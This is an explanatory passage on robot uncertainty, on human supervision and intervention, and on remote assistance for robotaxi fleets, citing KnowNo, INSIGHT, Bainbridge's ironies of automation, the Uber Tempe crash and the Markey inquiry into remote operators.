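KnowNo also assumes that the robot has correctly identified the objects around it. When someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter, the robot should ask which they mean. If its camera system misses the plastic bowl, the instruction seems clear, and the robot may put the metal bowl in the microwave.

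The guarantee covers the choice of plan but not the movement that follows. This is why the kitchen robot chose the right plan for 87% of tasks but finished only 76%.

### Robots that output movements

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction and directly produces the robot's next movements as a stream of numbers for the arm and gripper. It doesn't choose from a list of options, such as which drawer to open. Mistakes often build up gradually, as when the gripper drifts away from the object it should grasp. Variation between possible movements isn't a clear warning of a mistake, because there may be several good ways to pick up a cup.

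In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) trained a small separate model to detect problems as they develop. Their robot arm used π0-FAST, a vision-language-action model that outputs each short movement as a sequence of tokens. For every token, INSIGHT calculates four measures of uncertainty, including how widely π0-FAST spreads probability over the possible tokens. The small model uses the whole sequence of measures to estimate whether the robot needs help at that step.

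The researchers trained one version on labels that an expert had to supply for every step, and another only on whether each attempt succeeded. On familiar tasks in a toy kitchen, such as lifting a carrot, the first version caught 78% of the steps where the robot needed help, and 80% of its alarms were right. The second version's alarms were right 85% of the time, but it caught only 19% of such steps.

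Karli and colleagues compared INSIGHT with conformal prediction, using a single uncertainty score for each burst of movement. They set the threshold so that conformal prediction should miss no more than 20% of the steps where the robot needed help, but this guarantee did not limit false alarms. The method missed 18% of those steps, and only 32% of its alarms were right. Its overall accuracy was 48%, about the same as chance.

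SentryVLA, the system by Lyu and colleagues, is designed to choose better movements before anyone has to step in. Its control model proposes ten movements, and a second model predicts how far each one is from what an expert would do. The robot carries out the one with the smallest predicted difference. In 300 simulated trials, choosing movements this way raised the success rate from 56% to 73%, while picking one of the ten at random gave 57%.

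SentryVLA uses conformal prediction to put an upper limit on the predicted difference. But the correction adds the same amount to all ten movements, so it doesn't affect which one the robot chooses. The better success rate came from the second model's predictions, not from the statistical guarantee.

Another part of SentryVLA compares the control model's internal state with its states during successful runs, and pauses the robot when the difference is too large. On the set of simulated tasks where token probability did no better than chance, a failed run looked more abnormal than a successful one 92% of the time. In a separate test on three other sets of tasks, the figure was only 56% to 71%. On a real arm working at the edge of its reach, the arm's own safety system triggered an emergency stop in all 20 trials without the monitor, and in 4 of 20 with it. The monitor halted the robot early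 in the other 16, which is safer but still leaves a person to finish the job.

In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) describe a robot that looks up similar expert demonstrations in a memory, proposes a movement, and predicts how far that movement is from what an expert would do. If the predicted distance is above a threshold, an expert supplies the movement instead. The researchers set the threshold by counting failures of whole tasks.

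To choose the threshold, the researchers have the robot run complete tasks at many candidate thresholds and count the failures at each. Suppose the robot should fail at no more than 20% of tasks. If its true failure rate were 20%, it would fail 13 or fewer of 100 tasks less than 5% of the time, so a threshold passes a test at the 5% level only if the robot fails 13 or fewer. Because one of many candidates could pass by luck, the researchers make the test stricter as the number of candidates grows. Among the thresholds that pass, they choose the one at which the robot asks for help least often.

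The method reached its target in 11 of 12 combinations of control model and task set, all in simulation. With π0-FAST, average success rose from 62.8% to 72.0%. When the robot asked for help equally often but at random moments, success reached only 65.5%, so the timing mattered. But the expert supplied 49% of the movements. On the longest tasks, the robot asked for help at 66% of its decision points and succeeded 43% of the time. The expert was another trained program, so the experiment did not test how well people would cope with so many requests.

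In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on robot manipulation up to April 2026 and called this kind of intervention immature. They distinguished between methods with formal guarantees, methods with statistical support, and methods that have only worked in tests. By that standard, Liu and colleagues' threshold has statistical support, while INSIGHT's alarms and SentryVLA's monitor have only worked in tests.

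### Unclear instructions and tasks the robot cannot do

A robot can be unsure because it doesn't know what the person wants or because it can't do what they want. Asking "Which drawer?" helps if the instruction was vague, but not if the robot can't open either drawer and needs somebody to take over the arm or do the job by hand. A robot can use a single measure of uncertainty to decide when to stop, but not which kind of help to request.

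Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, separate the two by turning the choice of movement back into a multiple-choice question. The control model proposes ten movements. A second model predicts the camera image after each movement, and a third describes the result, for example that the robot puts a block in the right-hand hole. A vision-language model then compares the descriptions with the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option, and conformal prediction determines which options remain.

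If one movement remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks a question in words. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take control and correct the movement.

For example, a user might ask the robot to put a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, when all ten proposed movements go to the right-hand hole. A vision-language model tends to pick that hole with high confidence, even though the user may be left-handed. Yuan and colleagues have the model first list what the user could mean and give each meaning a probability. If the model gives a 20% probability that the user is left-handed, "none of the above" also gets about 20%, because no proposed movement reaches the left-hand hole. That may be enough to keep "none of the above" among the possible answers, so that the robot asks the user a question. If the user is left-handed, the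 robot can then ask for a correction.

In a task where the arm put a cup in one of two bins, choosing movements without calibration raised success by 45 percentage points when instructions were clear but only 15 when they were vague. Adding calibration and questions raised success with vague instructions by another 15 points. With 20 trials of each kind, this last gain was three trials, so it could easily be chance.

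The evidence on human effort is a little stronger, because the same pattern appeared in two tasks on a real arm and one in simulation. In the cup task, help took up 6% of the robot's steps with Yuan and colleagues' system, compared with 10% when a person watched and decided when to step in, and 16% when the robot asked for help whenever several copies of its control model disagreed. But they counted each question as one step no matter how long the answer took, which favours a system that replaces takeovers with questions. Their guarantee also depends on accurate descriptions. If the second model wrongly predicts that the block will slide into the hole, the robot may go ahead and jam it.

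A robot that is unsure which object a person means may be able to resolve some of the doubt alone. Zhang and colleagues' system looks up similar past cases and counts how often the vision-language model was right, using Beta distributions like the one in the counting model of trust. The situation is unfamiliar if there are few similar cases, and the model is unreliable in that kind of situation if there are many but it was often wrong. The robot can then ask about the remaining objects or move an obstacle to get a better view.

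### Asking too often

Each question takes someone's time, so the answer should be worth more than that time. In the break-even calculation, letting a robot act is worth pG − (1 − p)L, which equals p(G + L) − L. A question is therefore worth the increase it produces in the success rate p, multiplied by (G + L), the gain from a success plus the loss from a failure. In the dishes example, G + L is 3 + 27, or 30 minutes, so a question that takes half a minute is worth asking if it raises the success rate by more than about 1.7 percentage points. If the robot already succeeds 99% of the time, even a perfect answer is worth only 18 seconds.

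The right balance between early warnings and fewer interruptions depends on how much harm a failure would do. In a real-time test, the version of INSIGHT trained on step labels raised an average of 0.71 alarms per successful attempt, compared with 0.12 for the version trained only on outcomes. In failed attempts, the step-label version raised its first alarm at about step 6 instead of step 8. Two steps of extra warning might justify the interruptions when a robot is handling wine glasses, but probably not when it is handling plastic cups.

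Help is also less useful if the person can't improve on what the robot would have done. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) studies robots that explore places such as tunnels while a remote operator suggests routes. A common rule is to raise an alarm when the robot has barely moved for a set time, whoever is on duty. Jiang and colleagues instead trained a system on 134 simulated missions to predict how much progress the robot would make with and without help. The system learns to ask when help is likely to be useful, based partly on how the operator's earlier interventions turned out.

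In simulations and a test with a real robot, this system explored more efficiently than the fixed rule and raised fewer unnecessary alarms. It helped novices without making experts perform worse. But its training reward can favor asking for help even where the robot could have managed alone, because a request that leads to progress earns between 6 and 11 points, while a step of progress without help earns 1.

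A robot's reported rate of asking for help also depends on whether researchers count trials or steps. KnowNo's food-sorting arm asked for help in 92% of trials but at only 58% of steps, and a company could truthfully advertise either figure. KnowNo also keeps its lists of options short on average, but it can still ask many questions because the robot asks whenever a list has more than one option. Two lists of two options lead to two questions, while a list of one and a list of three lead to only one, although both pairs average two options per list.

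Conformal prediction fixes the error rate and lets the number of questions vary. An owner may prefer to limit the questions instead, for example to five a day, in which case the robot should save them for the jobs where an answer would help most. This gives up the guaranteed error rate, because on a difficult day more than five jobs may need help.

A robot can get more out of limited help by learning from it. Yuan and colleagues gave three methods the same number of human corrections and used the corrections to train a small add-on to the control model. Training on corrections from their own method raised the success rate for vague instructions by 15 percentage points in both tasks on the real arm. In the block task, robots trained on corrections from the other two methods sometimes failed or used only one of the two holes.

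Liu and colleagues' robot adds each correction to its memory of demonstrations. Over several rounds in simulation, it succeeded more often and asked for help less often. But every update changes how the robot behaves, so the old threshold no longer guarantees the target. The researchers must recalibrate after each round by running complete tasks from the same starting positions for every candidate threshold. A simulator can reset the scene automatically, but in a real kitchen somebody would have to put everything back each time.

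## People who watch a robot and step in

The delivery robot in Tallinn sent no request for help before it ran the red light, so only a person who was already watching could have stopped it.

To intervene successfully, a supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide whether to step in, do so, and later hand control back to the robot. Supervisors fail to notice a problem when they are looking elsewhere or have watched for a long time while nothing happened. They misunderstand it when they have lost track of what the robot was doing. If they trust the robot too much, they wait when they should act, and if they trust it too little, they interrupt when it would have coped. They act clumsily when they are out of practice, and they hand back control badly when they leave the robot heading towards another obstacle.

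Small chances of error compound across a supervisor's steps, as they do in a robot's own multi-step tasks. A supervisor with a 90% chance of getting each of the first four steps right will rescue the robot only 66% of the time. The steps also have to fit within the time available. If a robot is 4 seconds from a collision and the supervisor takes 3 seconds to notice, only 1 second is left for the remaining steps.

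### Long watches and lost awareness

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, concludes from Mackworth's experiments on vigilance, the ability to stay alert for rare signals, that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Some plants made operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but people can copy numbers without taking them in.

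A person can also watch a robot without knowing what is going on. Situation awareness means perceiving what matters around the robot, understanding it, and anticipating what will happen next. Someone who drives a robot by hand keeps this knowledge up to date because they need it for every turn, while someone who only watches can do without it until the robot fails. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* describes how operators' attention deteriorates when they work with highly automated systems, leaving them "out of the loop" when they have to take over.

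*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* describes an "automation conundrum," in which supervisors become less likely to notice critical information and intervene effectively as automation becomes more reliable. Suppose a robot fails on 10 tasks in 1,000 and its supervisor catches 80% of the failures, leaving 2 uncaught. A better robot fails on only 4 tasks in 1,000, but its supervisor pays less attention and catches only 40% of the failures. That leaves 2.4 uncaught, slightly more than with the first robot. If the supervisor caught more than 50%, fewer than 2 would go uncaught. Whether a more reliable robot makes people safer therefore depends on how quickly supervisors' attention falls as reliability rises, which may differ from one job to another.

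### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants. Designers often see the human operator as unreliable, so they automate every task they can. The operator is left with the tasks nobody knew how to automate, including handling emergencies. Emergencies are the hardest part of the job, and automation has taken away the routine work that would have prepared the operator for them.

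She describes how an experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to keep correcting. Physical skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time watching may have become a beginner again. If they take over and the process responds badly, they will find it hard to tell whether the machine is faulty or they have misjudged the controls. They also have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

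The operator also has little knowledge of the current situation. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly can't prepare this way and must act on very little information. She argues that failures that develop within seconds need an automatic response, and that nobody should build the system if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

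For slower failures, Bainbridge suggests that operators take manual control for a short time in every shift, or practice on a simulator. She also wants automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a fault can hide it until the fault is beyond control. A robot arm that keeps tightening its grip on a slipping glass would have this problem. She rejects making the automation fail more often to keep people alert, since they would stop trusting it. Her last irony is that the most successful automation may need the most spending on training, because its operators get the least practice.

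The argument applies to some robots more than others. The owner of a kitchen robot has probably put away dishes for decades and will not soon forget how. They can take the glass out of the robot's hand and finish the job. But a remote supervisor has to work through a joystick or a map on a screen, a skill they can lose or may never have had.

### More automation and slower recovery

If Bainbridge is right, more automation should improve routine work but make people worse at recovering when the automation fails. Onnasch and colleagues tested this in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment, they calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if every increase in automation raised the measured outcome and −1 if every increase lowered it.

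| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation helped with routine work but hurt recovery when the automation failed. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Effects on workload and situation awareness followed the same pattern but were weaker, and individual experiments gave conflicting results.

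Recovery suffered most when the automation went from helping people assess a situation to choosing actions for them. Among the experiments that included this change, the average correlation with recovery was −0.90. A semi-autonomous robot chooses and carries out its own actions, so it belongs with the automation that hurt recovery more. However, only two of those experiments seem to have measured recovery, and both came from the same research group. Rank correlations also show the direction of an effect, not its size, so a designer can't use them to estimate how many seconds a supervisor will lose.

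In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025), Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues give a figure in seconds. They had 204 students direct simulated air traffic and keep aircraft from coming too close together. For half the students, the automation highlighted conflicts, which were pairs of aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude, and the student decided what to do. For the other half, the automation resolved the conflicts itself. Both versions missed 6 of the 30 conflicts, which the students had to find and resolve unaided.

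Students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts that the automation missed, but they did not miss significantly more of those conflicts themselves. In air traffic control, where a conflict can take minutes to develop, a 12-second delay may do no harm. With the same delay, a supervisor watching a robot drive towards a kerb would usually step in too late.

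The students also rated their workload, fatigue and trust every three minutes, on scales from 1 to 10. The odds of catching a missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75 when workload was one point above a student's own average, and by a factor of 1.40 when fatigue was. A one-point rise in trust increased the odds by a factor of 1.36, which is surprising if trust makes people watch less. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that students may have trusted the automation more as they learned to predict its mistakes. In an earlier experiment by Griffiths and others, a rise in trust slowed recovery, but the new experiment did not reproduce that result, so it would be premature to use a supervisor's trust rating as a warning sign.

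Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone can use results like these to predict performance in complex workplaces, which they think differ from simple systems in kind, not just in degree. Their doubt is fair when it comes to precise predictions. Most of the experiments in the meta-analysis used students, who had no skills from years of practice to lose.

### When novices and experienced users step in

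In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) studied how people decide to intervene when a robot is exploring unknown tunnels. They recruited 27 staff and PhD students from an Australian research agency and a university. Eleven were novices, 11 had some background in robotics or AI but were new to the study's simulator, and five were experienced.

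Each person supervised a simulated tracked robot in four tunnels, using its camera pictures and a map that grew as the robot explored. The goal was to cover as much ground as possible in a limited time. When people thought the robot was in difficulty, they could intervene once per tunnel by placing a waypoint, a spot on the map for it to drive to. The researchers had recorded the robot's behaviour in advance, so everyone saw the same events until they intervened. The session stopped as soon as someone placed a waypoint, and the researchers later ran the simulation forward to see how much the robot would have explored.

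In each tunnel the robot eventually ran into a planned failure, such as getting stuck in a narrow passage. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the other two groups, who waited until nearer the failure. Novices reacted to obvious signs of trouble, such as a robot that had stopped or was close to a wall. More experienced people gave it time to recover. One participant with intermediate experience waited 10 to 20 seconds because the robot sometimes solved the problem in that time.

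The robot explored more after interventions by intermediate and experienced users than it did alone. After novices' interventions, it did not explore significantly more than it would have alone, and in some cases it explored less. Novices and intermediates often pointed the robot in a poor direction, which led to detours, and in the first tunnel they sent it into a narrow passage. They had noticed the trouble but gave the robot a bad instruction when they handed control back, so timing may not be the main reason some interventions helped less than others.

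In the third tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help. It made no serious mistake until near the end, when it chose a long passage it had already explored over a short new one. Only a few people recognised and corrected this error. Most had already used their single intervention on something less important, or had not seen that the robot was wasting time. A supervisor has much less to notice when a robot moves smoothly in the wrong direction than when it is stuck against a wall.

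Novices were not aware that they did worse. Among the 19 people who rated their confidence in their interventions out of 10, novices averaged 7.0, experienced users 6.8 and intermediates 4.2. If a company let supervisors decide when they were ready to work alone, some would start before they were ready.

All but two of the 27 participants said they would help if the robot asked, and the other two had no preference. Most also wanted the robot to start the exchange by asking (the published statistics imply 16 or 17 people). This preference looked stronger among novices, and experienced people seemed readier to step in unasked, but the difference between the groups was not significant. If novices are poor judges of when to step in, they have good reason to want the robot to ask, as long as it can detect when it needs help.

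With only five experienced users, one or two unusual people could have changed that group's results considerably. The analysis also appears to treat the 108 interventions as independent, although each person made four, which makes the differences between groups look more certain than they are. The robot was recorded and could not respond to what people did, so nobody could learn from seeing the result of an intervention.

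Waiting also made sense in this task because a stuck robot in a simulated tunnel loses only a few seconds of exploring. If waiting 10 seconds gives the robot a 50% chance of freeing itself and a bad waypoint would waste a minute, a patient supervisor does well. On a road, a 10-second delay could kill someone, and the novices' habit of stepping in early would be better.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crossing. The car was driving itself, while an operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the seconds before the crash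 in detail.

| Seconds before impact | The car's driving system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 71 km/h | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", and predicts that she will stay still or move along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Still looking down |
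| 1.5 | Finds an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an imminent collision and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control when the operator steers | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | Hits the woman at about 63 km/h | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

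The sensors detected the woman in time. But each time the system reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions, so it couldn't determine that she was walking across the road. Its designers also hadn't accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them and the operators encountered them routinely.

The operator's phone was streaming a television programme for the whole trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road about 23 minutes before the crash. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the woman and start to respond, and could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. This operator had about one second left to respond after noticing her.

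About 19 minutes before the crash, the system sounded an alert because it was switching itself off, and the operator took the wheel 3 seconds later. The alarm before the crash came only 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed the system to wait one second in an emergency, partly so that the operator could take over, but it gave no signal when that second began. Uber added the delay because it was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. If hard braking could no longer prevent a crash after that second, the system would not brake hard just to make the crash less severe. This is an extreme form of Bainbridge's irony, because the operator was left to handle the hardest moment of the drive with no signal that it had begun.

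Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic brakes during self-driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. When Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, its brakes avoided a collision in 17 and slowed the car to below 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real results might have been worse. But in an independent test on a closed course, the standard car also either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

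Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which let it run more cars. The job now required the remaining operator to look away from the road at times, and there was no one beside her who would have seen the phone.

A camera filmed the operator, but managers rarely looked at the recordings unless someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, such checks caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine. Because the checks were only occasional, Uber should have suspected that there were more violations. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings, and she had received an award for her performance in late 2017.

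The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road, and that Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of operators contributed. It also blamed the woman's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs, and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. It described the operator's long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less carefully because it seldom fails.

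The operator had put her phone in place before the drive began, so a decline in vigilance during the drive doesn't explain what happened. Complacency built up over months is more plausible. She had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. Those trips gave her plenty of evidence that she could look away, but on almost all of them nobody had stepped in front of the car.

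### Monitoring the supervisor's attention

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in the car and left Volvo's automatic braking on. It limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two. Two hours is still four times Bainbridge's half hour. Uber also installed a camera that chimes and sends a report to the supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looks away from the road for several seconds.

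A chime that sounded after the operator had looked down for 3 seconds might not have saved the woman in Tempe. The operator looked down 6 seconds before the impact, so she would have heard the chime with 3 seconds left. To stop in time, she would have had to brake hard about 2 seconds before the impact, which left one second to look up, see the woman and press the pedal. The reports to her supervisor could have helped more. She looked down for at least 3 seconds seven times in the last three minutes alone, so a supervisor would probably have learned of her habit weeks earlier.

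Drivers of ordinary cars have no supervisor to receive such reports. In partly automated cars, the system steers and controls the speed while the driver must keep watching. The NTSB found that inattention and overreliance on the automation contributed to crashes in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018. It asked six manufacturers to find better ways of sensing whether drivers are engaged and alerting them when they are not.

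Studies disagree about how much partial automation changes drivers' behaviour, which led Vasta and Biondi (2025) to undertake a meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*. Some studies had found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when the automation was on. Some had found an unsuitable level of mental workload, and others about the same workload as in manual driving. A reminder tuned to one group of drivers could therefore give another group mostly false alarms.

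A camera can detect that a driver is looking at the road, but not whether they understand what they see, which is also part of supervising the automation. A sensor in the steering wheel detects even less, because a driver can rest a hand on the wheel while watching a film. If a reminder system led to fewer long glances away from the road, that would be encouraging, but the important measure is whether drivers catch more of the automation's mistakes.

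People who watch robots remotely may also have to choose which of several video feeds to look at. In *Attune*, Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026) point out that designers have little evidence on how a robot should behave to attract or release a supervisor's attention. They built a tool that records a person's eye movements as the person uses six camera views to watch two robots work. Afterwards, the person replays some of the moments when their gaze moved and explains why it did. A language model then uses those explanations to label other moments and summarise the person's habits.

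In tests by Zhou and colleagues, some patterns of attention were common to many people, while others varied with the person and the scene, which is a reason to doubt that one screen layout will suit every supervisor. The research is meant to apply to pavement delivery robots, among others, but participants watched recordings of only two robots and didn't have to rescue either one. People may also be wrong about why they looked where they did, especially if they explain it several minutes later.

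Dilly's operators in Seoul now work on call, so they mostly avoid long periods of monitoring. But an operator who was busy with something else starts without knowing the situation. There is time to catch up if the robot is waiting on a pavement, but there may not be if it has stopped halfway across a nine-lane road.

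## Remote assistance for fleets and home robots

A remote operator can help a robot by answering its question, suggesting a path or driving it. Answers and suggestions are forms of remote assistance, because the robot still controls its own motion. Driving the robot is teleoperation. How much harm an operator's mistake can do depends on the kind of help and on who makes the final decision.

### Who has the final say

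Much of the public detail about remote assistance comes from companies that run driverless taxis and lorries in the United States. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey sent 14 questions about remote staff to seven of these companies. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, compared its staff to the dispatchers who advise human drivers (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). All of the seven companies except Tesla said their staff cannot drive a vehicle remotely.

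| Kind of help | Example | Who decides how the vehicle moves |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a question | Whether a school bus has its signals on | The vehicle, though it may treat the answer as fact |
| Suggesting a path | Two lane changes to get past a blocked pick-up area | The vehicle, which can refuse or wait |
| Teleoperation | Moving a stranded car out of the way | The person, within limits that the vehicle enforces |

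When a Motional robotaxi needs help choosing a path, the company says, it stops, describes the situation to a remote agent and proposes a plan, which the agent approves or replaces. The car then checks its surroundings again and moves only if the path is clear. Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, pointed to a video of one of its cars delaying a suggested manoeuvre because a cyclist was about to cross its path.

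The person's approval can still matter a great deal. May Mobility's vehicles can reject an agent's suggestion, but they need an agent's permission to make driving choices outside their pre-approved behaviour.

Tesla's letter describes direct control as a last resort, for moving a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. An operator can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool, between a suggestion and teleoperation, with which a specially trained agent could move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle. Waymo does not count this as remote driving, and said in February that it had never used the tool outside training.

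California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a January draft of the state's rules, would require every remote assistant to be able to immobilise the car or bring it to a controlled stop. This would include assistants who can otherwise only advise the car on where to go.

### How many robots one person can help

The number of robots that one operator can look after is called fan-out. Suppose each robot runs unaided for an average time U and then needs a rescue that takes the operator an average time R. One full cycle lasts U + R, and the robot uses R of the operator's time in each cycle, so

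fan-out ≈ (U + R) / R.

If a robot runs for 57 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of help, the fan-out is 60/3, or 20, about the number of robots that one Dilly operator oversees. Halving the rescue time to 1.5 minutes or doubling the time between rescues to 114 minutes would raise the fan-out to 39, so a screen that helps the operator work faster can increase fan-out as much as a more reliable robot can.

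The formula gives an upper limit, because it assumes that each robot needs help just as the operator finishes with the last one. In practice, two robots sometimes get stuck at the same time and one has to wait. If the times vary randomly, following an exponential distribution (a common assumption in queueing theory), a stuck robot in a fleet of 20 waits an average of about 9 minutes for its 3-minute rescue. With 10 robots, the average wait drops to about 2 minutes, but the operator is idle half the time, and a company has to pay for that idle time if it wants quick rescues.

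Waits get much longer when the same problem stops many robots at once. If all 20 stop together, the average wait is 28.5 minutes and the last robot waits 57 minutes, even though the robots are no less reliable on an ordinary day and the operator works just as fast.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in these requests created a backlog. Some responses came late, which added to the congestion.

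The city's account is harsher. According to *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a public hearing summary from the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes as a result.

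Two months later, Waymo reported having about 70 agents on duty worldwide. If it had the same number on the day of the stalls, and all 1,500 cars had needed help at once, each agent would have had about 21 cars to help. Even at one minute per car, the last would have waited about 20 minutes. This is only a rough illustration, since the cars did not all stall together and the agents also had other cities to serve.

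Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the disruption looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. The software did decide when to ask for confirmation, though. Waymo had introduced these requests as a precaution when its fleet was much smaller, and they overwhelmed its staff once enough cars were on the road.

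Waymo's remedy is to send its cars information about power cuts so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes a human check in unusual conditions, so it is an improvement only if the cars are right to be more decisive. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its agents are and can call in more agents or make fewer cars available. That works better when demand builds slowly, because in a sudden power cut the cars are already in traffic. When this happened to Waymo, it had to tell its fleet to pull over and then bring the cars back in waves.

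Clearing a jam may also require someone to look at more than one car. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking each other. If agents take requests one at a time from a shared queue, the first car they help may have nowhere to go until someone moves the car in front.

Sometimes the quickest help comes from a person at the scene. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that when a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, a police officer got in the car and drove it out of the way.

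### What the companies disclosed

Senator Edward J. Markey's office published *Remote Back Seat Operators* in March 2026. Its main finding is that all seven companies refused to say how often their staff help the vehicles. May Mobility argued that companies measure this in different ways, so the numbers could mislead. Waymo and Tesla cited trade secrets, and Nuro cited security and confidentiality. Aurora said only that the frequency varies.

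Waymo also argued that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive. A car may send a request even when it could confidently proceed, and in the vast majority of cases it resolves the question before an agent answers. This is a fair objection to counting requests, but Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions led to human input that changed the car's plan. That figure would avoid the problem, and Waymo withheld it too.

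Motional reported that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 were about getting around unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% by 2026. This suggests that its cars have become better at dealing with obstacles, but it does not show that they need less help overall, because the share would also fall if other kinds of request increased.

Staffing gives a rough upper limit on how much help Waymo's cars receive. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That comes to 11,760 hours of agent time a week, spread over 400,000 trips. Even if no agent were ever idle, the average trip could receive only about 1 minute and 46 seconds of help. The cars must therefore do most of their driving without human attention. But an exchange with an agent often lasts only seconds, so the limit leaves room for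 several on every trip.

The companies also differed in how long a message takes to travel between the vehicle and the agent. The table gives the delays Markey's office lists, with a dash where it lists none, and how far a vehicle going 10 mph would travel during the typical delay.

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case | Distance at 10 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms | 0.4–0.6 m |
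| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | – | 0.7 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – | 0.9 m |
| Waymo, Philippines | 250 ms | – | 1.1 m |
| Motional, vehicle to agent | 300 ms | – | 1.3 m |
| Motional, agent to vehicle | 80 ms | – | 0.4 m |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms | – |

In teleoperation, transmission delays add to the operator's reaction time. If the picture takes 250 milliseconds to reach the operator, the operator takes one second to react, and the command takes another 250 milliseconds to get back, a car at 10 mph travels 6.7 metres before it begins to brake. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Tesla, the only company that allows its staff to drive remotely, gave no figure for delay.

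Delay should matter less for remote assistance. Waymo says an agent's reply takes seconds in total, and that the car keeps control and avoids collisions by itself in the meantime. An extra tenth of a second on the link from the Philippines is small by comparison. Markey's office also objects to overseas staff on other grounds, including security and the fact that about half of Waymo's agents have Philippine driving licences instead of American ones. Waymo replied that it trains them on local road rules and leaves the most complex tasks to staff in the United States.

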